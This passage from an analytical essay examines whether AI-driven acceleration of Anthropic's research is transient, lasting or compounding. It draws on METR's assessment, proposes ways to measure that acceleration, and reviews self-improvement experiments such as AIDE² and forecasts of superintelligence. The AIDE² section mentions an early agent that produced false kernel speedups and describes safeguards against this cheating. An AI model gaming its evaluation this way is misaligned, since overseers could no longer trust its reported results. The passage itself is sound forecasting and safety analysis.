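| 4x (Anthropic's March poll) | 2.1x | 1.8x | 27 |
| 6.7x (simple estimate from 45x code) | 2.9x | 2.2x | 34 |
| 12x (informal staff reports, October) | 3.9x | 2.9x | 45 |

The measured slope of 29 points falls between the fourth and fifth rows. It fits the staff's poll better than it fits the more sceptical estimates, but the poll was from March, while the slope averages a year in which uplift was probably rising. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x corresponds to about 23 to 43 points a year, which nearly includes the slopes for Kwa's 2.5x and the staff's 12x.

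Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That forecast now looks too low, although 1.3x would not have surprised METR. The comparison also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration. If something else caused part of it, a smaller speedup from AI would explain the rest.

### Other possible causes

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. The slope rose by about 14 points a year, so AI would account for about 11 of those points and other causes for about three. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

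METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This is compatible with the 80%, because the cause of an acceleration can change while the pace stays the same. For example, a new training method might have raised the pace at first, and AI might then have supplied more of the gain as that method's easy improvements ran out.

METR rejects faster growth in training compute more firmly than any other rival cause. It had internal figures for each kind of training and was confident that compute growth did not explain the change. A one-off gain from Anthropic's move to a larger class of models is still possible, because the company could have put more compute into a single run while total compute stayed on trend.

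Hiring could also matter, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Under Greenblatt's formula, having twice as many researchers as the old trend predicts makes research 1.46 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which research staff normally grow about 3x a year, so Anthropic would have needed sixfold growth to reach twice the trend in one year. Hiring could plausibly explain part of the acceleration, but only extraordinary hiring could explain most of it. METR examined headcount data, but the results are not public.

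The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives a more serious alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that the industry's acceleration that year came mainly from OpenAI and coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for reasoning. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. They sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and the slope looked roughly constant before and after that change.

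The coding agents of 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, we might expect OpenAI to have accelerated a second time, since its researchers also use coding agents heavily. But the public index shows only one doubling at each company.

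The argument has some weaknesses. The data for any one company are sparse and exclude OpenAI's unreleased models. METR also saw internal measurements of Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still judged that AI was the main cause by October 2026. But METR's account of late 2025, when other factors mattered more, is quite close to nostalgebraist's. The two explanations predict different future trends. A late gain from reasoning training should level off, or at most hold the pace steady, while growing AI assistance should keep raising the pace.

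A company can also improve its index score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's tests. However, nostalgebraist also finds the late-2025 change in the ordinary ECI, which is some evidence against this explanation. Neither index can rule out broader tuning that improves models at every task with a clear answer but much less at open-ended work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

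### How much of the credit belongs to experiment compute

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which a company has reason to increase when its researchers speed up.

Under Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra chip is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If AI multiplies labour by K, each extra chip becomes K^0.55 times as valuable. A company that pays the same price per chip should then keep adding chips until compute has also grown K-fold. Research is then K times as fast. Measured in doublings, 55% of the increase comes from labour and 45% from compute.

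Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for experiment compute and 20% for other causes. One Anthropic researcher METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits the idea that chips became more valuable as coding became easier. METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can add more compute.

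The weakest assumption is that extra chips always cost the same. A company must buy them in a tight market or take them away from training and paying customers. If the price rises steeply, the company adds fewer chips, and AI's estimated share of the acceleration is larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5x with each doubling. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the share stays below 75% even when the cost rises 4x.

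AI's share would also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to move chips to its researchers. For the share to reach 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment, measured in doublings, after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very unlikely, because developers pay close attention to how they divide their compute. A larger exponent for labour would also raise AI's share, but Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, the exponent should be below 0.55.

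All of these calculations estimate how many chips Anthropic added from how many it should have wanted. For example, if training compute stays on trend, doubling overall progress takes a research speedup of 2.5x. If labour and experiment compute grow together, each must be 2.5 times its normal level. Experiment compute normally triples every year, so it would have had to grow about 7.5x in a year. If Anthropic's budget resembled OpenAI's in 2024, experiments already used about 90% of R&D compute, so moving chips from final training runs to experiments could not have supplied much of this growth. Anthropic would have needed many new chips, or chips that used to serve customers.

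The company may have been able to afford them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10x a year, compared with 3x to 4x for OpenAI. But this growth also makes it harder to identify the cause, because a company with ten times the revenue might have bought more experiment compute even if AI had not helped its researchers. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by adding to September's single snapshot and publishing its experiment compute for each quarter since early 2025.

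Whether AI should get credit for chips that it made more useful depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. In the example, AI with normal experiment compute would have made research 1.66 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast. The extra chips without AI would have given a little over 1.3x, and the two together gave 2x. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because of AI, then without AI it would not have had them either, and AI caused the whole increase. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the chips this way.

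That broad definition works for predicting next year's pace at a company that can keep buying chips, but not for modelling a software-only feedback loop, which has to sustain itself when the supply of chips stops growing. If Tadepalli is right, a forecaster who puts METR's 80% into such a model would overestimate the loop's strength. If much of the gain came from compute, policy limits on R&D compute would also slow progress more than the 80% suggests.

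### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

Anthropic has revised its view of AI's contribution several times in 2026. In its February risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Besides criticising the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

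Kwa notes that in April Anthropic still judged AI to be far from doubling the company's pace, and attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to other causes. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a much larger effect, saying that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private report was less certain that the acceleration was below 2x. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2x, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to 2x.

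METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about current risk but disputed part of its reasoning about acceleration.

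Some of these figures measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August estimate as a comparison between research with AI and the same research without it. METR's 1.9x compares the current pace of model improvement with the pace before October 2025. The August estimate should be higher than METR's if AI already helped a little in early 2025, but it could be lower if hiring or new methods also sped up progress.

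In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge what counts as leading in the same ways Claude would.

The 26% is Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure progress. If that share took no human time, people could do the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, and research labour would speed up by 1.35x. Supervising Claude would reduce that gain, while Claude's help with the work that people lead would add to it. The projects Claude leads may also be mostly routine. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers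 reported "signs of life".

The speed of the increase matters more than its level. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than what Claude already leads. The first quarter of a job is usually the easiest to automate, so the trend could slow even if models keep improving at the same rate.

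### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires that the pace of progress has doubled, or is expected to, and that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra notes that the requirement about cause, in the version that took effect in July 2026, distinguishes AI automating research from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said so four days later.

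METR's 1.9x does not by itself show whether the first condition is met. It compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, a relatively slow period for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models had once sustained 17 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 would be only 1.7 times as fast. But a company that expects its next models to go beyond 2x can meet the condition before any measured speedup does so.

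The second condition contrasts AI with compute, so it again matters how experiment compute is counted. On Tadepalli's figures, AI alone accounts for 44% of the acceleration, which would put the pace at about 1.4 times the old one. Anthropic could still call it plausible that AI was the cause, since the policy does not require proof. But two companies with the same measurements could reach different decisions if only one of them counted the extra chips as an effect of AI.

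### Data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before any later training. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

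Loss avoids some of the problems with a capability index. Developers do not have to keep finding harder tests, and tuning a model to benchmarks after pretraining does not affect loss. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Much of the progress that matters for research could therefore happen without changing loss.

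The two measures are more useful together. If a company's index speeds up while its loss stays on the old trend, the extra progress probably came after pretraining. At Anthropic, that would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, although AI might also have sped up the work on reinforcement learning. If loss starts to fall faster while training compute stays on trend, the company has been finding better pretraining methods or data faster than before. A late start on reasoning training would not explain that as easily.

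Outsiders can calculate a slope for Google DeepMind from the ECI scores of released Gemini models and test it for a break in the same way. Like the public data on Anthropic, these scores would leave out unreleased models, which in Anthropic's case helped to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change. Comparing the three companies would be most informative if each dated its models by when its own researchers could first use them and reported experiment compute for the same dates. If progress accelerated at all three after better internal models arrived, the acceleration would be hard to attribute to one company's hiring or training methods.

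## Telling a transient speedup from a compounding one

If a company doubled its pace of progress last year, the speedup is transient if the pace falls back to normal next year, lasting if it stays doubled, and compounding if it rises further. These outcomes differ in four things that a forecaster could measure, at least in principle.

| Measurement | Transient | Lasting | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
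| Time between successive equal gains | Shortens, then returns to its old length | Shortens once and stays there | Keeps shortening |
| Researcher uplift | Falls behind what the new pace needs | Grows just fast enough to hold the pace | Grows faster than that |
| Progress with all compute held fixed | Slows | Stays steady at best | Speeds up, if software alone drives the loop |
| Help to researchers from each new model generation | Less than the added difficulty of research | About equal to it | More than it |

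One way to tell the two apart could be to track how long each doubling of effective compute takes. At a normal growth rate of 12x a year, a doubling takes about 3.3 months, and at twice that pace it takes about 1.7 months. After that, the doubling time climbs back towards 3.3 months if the speedup is transient, and keeps falling if it compounds.

The row on fixed compute matters because a company that keeps buying chips can maintain or increase a doubled pace of progress even if its software feedback loop is weak.

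### Why a doubled pace fades if uplift stays constant

Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress overnight and then stops improving. Researchers now use up ideas twice as fast, but research input still only triples each year, which was just enough to offset the growing difficulty at the old pace.

In the simplest version of the growth model, the pace is proportional to research input divided by difficulty. With a normal pace of 1, the pace t years after the jump is:

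1 / (1 − 0.5 × 3^(−t))

This gives 2 at the start, 1.4 after six months, 1.2 after a year and 1.06 after two years. The company ends up about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule and stays there, although AI is still helping its researchers as much as it did on the first day.

The fade is slower if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.6, tripling research input increases effective input only 1.9x, so steady progress in the past implies that ideas got 1.9x harder each year instead of 3x. The pace is then still 1.35 after a year.

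In the simplest version, the company would need another threefold rise in research input, on top of normal growth, to hold a pace of 2 for the whole year. That rise could come from AI becoming more useful, but it could also come from extra chips or staff.

### What a second year of data could show

Three hypothetical companies each have a normal pace of 1 and a first-year pace of 2. In the second year, the pace falls to 1.3 at one company, stays at 2 at another and rises to 4 at the third. The first-year data are identical, so however accurate they are, they can't be used to predict which company's pace will fall, hold or rise.

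The second year's data might distinguish a transient speedup from a compounding one, depending on the size of the error. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate of 1.9x a 95% interval from 21% below it to 47% above it, and different choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The next table applies errors of the same relative size to each company's second year.

| Path | True pace in second year | Estimates within the 95% interval | Estimates across analysis choices | Normal years of progress in two years |
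|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Lasting | 2 | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 3.1 | 4 |
| Compounding | 4 | 3.2 to 5.9 | 2.3 to 6.1 | 6 |

With the narrower error, an estimate above 3.2 would point to compounding, but an estimate of 1.7 could come from either a transient or a lasting speedup. With the wider error, an estimate of 2.7 could come from either a lasting or a compounding speedup. Only the ranges for the transient and compounding paths do not overlap, and the gap between them is small.

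Real cases could be harder to tell apart, because a pace of 1.3 is a fairly sharp drop. In the simple model above, a company whose uplift stops growing after the first year averages a pace of about 1.5 in the second, which is even easier to confuse with 2.

Comparing the second year with the first, instead of with the old normal pace, removes one source of error. If an analyst sets the normal pace too low, both years look too fast by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still 0.65, 1 or 2.

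### Tests that measure the feedback directly

An index of model capability mixes AI's contribution with everything else that changed at the company. Experiments can separate them.

A developer could give each new generation of models the same private research problem, with the same compute, and measure how long each generation takes to reach a set result. If three successive models need 30, 20 and 10 days, the speedup is 1.5x from the first to the second and 2x from the second to the third.

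Whether such gains are large enough depends on how much harder research has become. The developer can measure this by giving its oldest model current problems. If that model once took 30 days to improve the developer's training method by 5%, and now takes 48 days to improve the next generation's method by the same amount, research has become 1.6x harder. A 1.5x gain from a new model would then be slightly too small to keep progress steady, while a 2x gain would speed it up.

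The problem and its solution must stay out of the training data, and the problem must be hard enough that the newest model doesn't finish it almost immediately. Otherwise the test will stop distinguishing between models, as the speed tests did.

A company could also randomly choose some groups within a team to work without AI for a month and compare their progress with that of the others. The trend across repeated tests would matter more than a single result. If groups with AI make twice as much progress as those without it in January, and still twice as much in July, uplift has stopped growing and the doubled pace should fade.

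Such a trial would be unpopular with staff, as METR's second trial was with developers, and a company in a race would be reluctant to slow its own work. The groups without AI would still use code and data that AI had produced, which would make AI's effect look smaller. Taking away only the newest model would be less disruptive and would measure how much one generation of models adds.

The most direct test of compounding is to run two copies of a system on the same budget. One copy uses the improvements from each round to search for more in the next, while the other keeps its original search method. If the first copy finds each new gain faster than the last, and the second does not, the first is getting better at improving itself.

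### Experiments in which AI improves its own tools

Researchers have run small versions of this last test. Huxiu describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks one, which reads its own source code and records of its failures, then proposes a change. The system tests the result on coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects.

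The agent's SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers kept the agent that proposed the changes fixed, the score reached only 39%, so improvements to that agent accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained. This is evidence of feedback, but we can't tell from the final scores whether later rounds went faster than earlier ones, and the language model inside the agent never changed.

In July 2026 the startup Weco released AIDE², which it presented as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent, which then works on tasks such as machine-learning engineering and GPU kernels. Over eight days without human help, the system ran 100 rounds, rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven successively stronger versions. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the resulting agent beat a version that Weco's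 engineers had tuned by hand for two years.

Weco took care to prevent cheating, which was apparently necessary because an early version produced many false speedups on the kernel tasks. The agents could not see the private scores used to select which versions survived, and every round had the same compute budget for evaluation.

The company rates self-improving systems on a four-level scale:

- Level 0: AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster by hand.
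- Level 1: self-improvement gives better value than human development.
- Level 2: the improved agent is itself a better improver.
- Level 3: progress keeps accelerating on the same budget.

Level 3 describes a compounding speedup. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE², though it also tested for Level 2 by using an improved version as the outer agent. That version reached its best result sooner than the original had, but the result was no better than the original's.

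A transient speedup would let the new outer agent reach the same best result as the original in, say, 20 rounds instead of 40, so it would lead only until the original caught up. The limit on that result may have come from parts of the system that stayed fixed. According to icompaas, a more advanced self-improving system still has a frozen layer, only higher up. A developer that also replaces the underlying language model might not meet the same limit.

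R-Zero, which Huxiu also describes, does change the language model. One copy of the model sets problems, another solves them, and both train on the results. The method raised one small model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points. But after several rounds, the answers the system trained on became less reliable and performance fell.

These experiments are all tiny compared with developing a frontier model, but they show that a system can improve itself for several rounds, and even get faster at it, without the gains continuing to compound.

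### The recursive reproduction number

An infectious disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. If an improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, its effects grow with each round of development. If it leads to less than one, they die away. The formula is:

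R = χ × a / σ

- a is the recursive gain, which is how much a small increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ is the share of that potential gain that survives testing, integration and training, and reaches the next system.
- σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. It has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution, which has the same symbol.

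Suppose one step in AI capability could make research 30% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people cannot check the AI's work quickly enough, leaving 15%. If the same step also makes further progress 20% harder, R is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75, and the speedup fades. If the company then speeds up its checks enough to keep 80% of the potential gain, R rises to 0.24 / 0.20, or 1.2, and the speedup compounds even though the model has not changed.

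The threshold is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived for loop strength. Burtsev adds the losses between a discovery and its use, and the time each round takes.

The length of a development cycle limits how quickly amplification can become visible. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can grow at most R-fold per cycle. With six-month cycles, the effect can grow by at most 21% a year if R is 1.1, which is too little to detect with a capability index, and by at most 125% a year if R is 1.5. A loop may therefore pass the threshold some time before progress visibly speeds up.

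In the basic model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress but also uses up ideas faster, and it doesn't change R. A company can therefore progress very quickly even when R is below 1.

In Burtsev's simulations, even a weak feedback loop can make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, arrive years sooner. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years. In one scenario, R begins at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before AGI, which arrives after 13 years. In another, R never gets much above 0.2, and AGI still arrives 2.7 years earlier than it would without feedback. These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the inputs. Even so, an R below 1 would be a poor reason to expect little effect from AI-driven research.

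Improvements can also spread between companies through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1, so measuring only one company could miss compounding across the industry.

The experiments described earlier could supply most of the inputs. Giving successive models the same problem, or taking the newest one away from part of a team, would help estimate a. Giving an old model current problems would help estimate σ. To estimate χ, a company could track AI-generated improvements from their first promising test to the next model's training run. If the expected gain in research productivity was 20% and the actual gain was 8%, χ would be 0.4.

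Burtsev stresses that the measurements should cover several development cycles, because R can change. It tends to fall as a line of research runs out of ideas and can jump when somebody finds a new one.

### Indicators that outsiders could follow

Few outsiders can run such experiments, so governments would have to rely on indirect signs. AISI uses the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, in which the whole process needs no human intervention. It reports that in some projects AI systems already propose and test their own ideas, though people judge which ones to pursue. Under this definition, the natural signs to watch are who chooses the research questions and who decides which results to trust.

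Such indicators measure automation, which is different from compounding. Even in a fully automated loop, the speedup fades if returns to software research are too low. In Burtsev's model, a loop can amplify itself while people remain involved, if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

The CSET workshop, held in July 2025, considered both automation and pace. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe about fifteen indicators and mark three as both especially valuable and fairly easy to collect:

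- the length of the tasks that AI can complete;
- measurements of research progress, such as changes in compute multipliers;
- the impressions of researchers at AI companies.

Only the measurements of research progress are direct evidence of whether a speedup is transient or compounding. If AI completes longer tasks and researchers are enthusiastic about it, that would show AI is becoming more useful, but for at least a year this would be consistent with any of the outcomes.

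The workshop report also sorts research skills into levels, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting the direction of research, and suggests timing how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. This could give some warning, but the report cautions that data on the highest levels may not appear until shortly before full automation. Changes in hiring would also be a late sign, since a company might stop relying on its researchers well before it changed how many it employed.

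Another of the workshop's indicators is whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do. If they do, progress could be very fast for years with researchers still central to it. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model. They contrast it with an explosion, a fizzle in which automation spreads but capabilities level off early, and a version of Amdahl's law in which a few human tasks limit overall progress.

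The workshop participants found it hard to agree on what any of this evidence would prove. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a basic limit, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automated more research tasks, those who expected fast progress could say this would speed up the automation of the rest, while those who expected slow progress could reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Each side could explain an unwelcome result as temporary, and the workshop report includes no result that both would accept as decisive.

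Forecasters could reduce this problem if each side stated in advance the probability it gives to a second-year pace below 1.6, between 1.6 and 3.2, or above 3.2 at a named company, measured by a method both sides have approved. A result that one side had considered unlikely would then damage that side's credibility, even if it didn't end the argument.

### What forecasters said about a threefold acceleration

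An earlier survey came closer to finding evidence that would lead the two sides to agree. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

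The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Outperforming people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference, because many forecasters already expected AI to do so by 2027. At least for this small group, success on month-long projects was therefore stronger evidence than success on shorter tasks.

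The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

In the example with three companies, the compounding path just meets the survey's condition, with six normal years of progress in two years, while the lasting path reaches only four. But a steady threefold pace would also meet the condition, even if it ended after two years. The 20% and 8% are therefore forecasts of a large acceleration, whether or not it compounds.

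The survey was also a pilot whose participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR published it more than a year before its assessment of Anthropic. Superforecasters are sometimes more optimistic than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

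### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) within a year. If researchers can now do a year's work in a month, better models should soon let them do it in less, and the next models should then arrive sooner. Mowshowitz also extrapolates from METR's assessment, and gets full recursive self-improvement in under a year.

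The evidence on uplift gives this argument some support. In the simple model, a doubling caused by constant uplift would have averaged about 1.5x over its first year. METR measured 1.9x, so something probably kept growing. Anthropic staff's estimates of uplift, though unreliable, rose from 4x in March to 12x by October, which suggests AI contributed. Extra experiment compute or hiring could also have helped sustain the pace.

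The time between equal gains is weaker evidence of compounding. It roughly halved in late 2025, but nothing published shows it falling again since. nostalgebraist thought the slope of Anthropic's progress looked constant after the change, which fits a lasting speedup better than a compounding one. However, with only a year of data, a slowly rising pace would look much the same as a constant one.

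Nobody has published a test at fixed compute. This is a serious gap for forecasts that software alone will drive an explosion, but less serious for Cotra's extrapolation, because Anthropic can probably keep adding chips for another year.

The material that Anthropic redacted may include evidence on how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, but METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine that material.

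Mowshowitz concludes from METR's assessment that no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration. That removes one reason to expect a slowdown soon. But Toner and colleagues point out that when no bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether one exists but hasn't started to matter yet.

The extrapolation also depends on superintelligence being close. On the compounding path in the example, the second year brings four normal years of progress, or about 60 points on Anthropic's index if the old slope was 15 points a year. That is nearly four times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. An index of well-specified tasks cannot show whether that gain would amount to superintelligence.

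If each path kept an even pace through its second year, Anthropic's best internal score would rise between October 2026 and April 2027 by about 30 points on the compounding path, 15 on the lasting path and 10 on the transient path. One model's score can be off by several points, so those six months might be enough to recognise compounding, but probably not to tell a lasting speedup from one that has started to fade.
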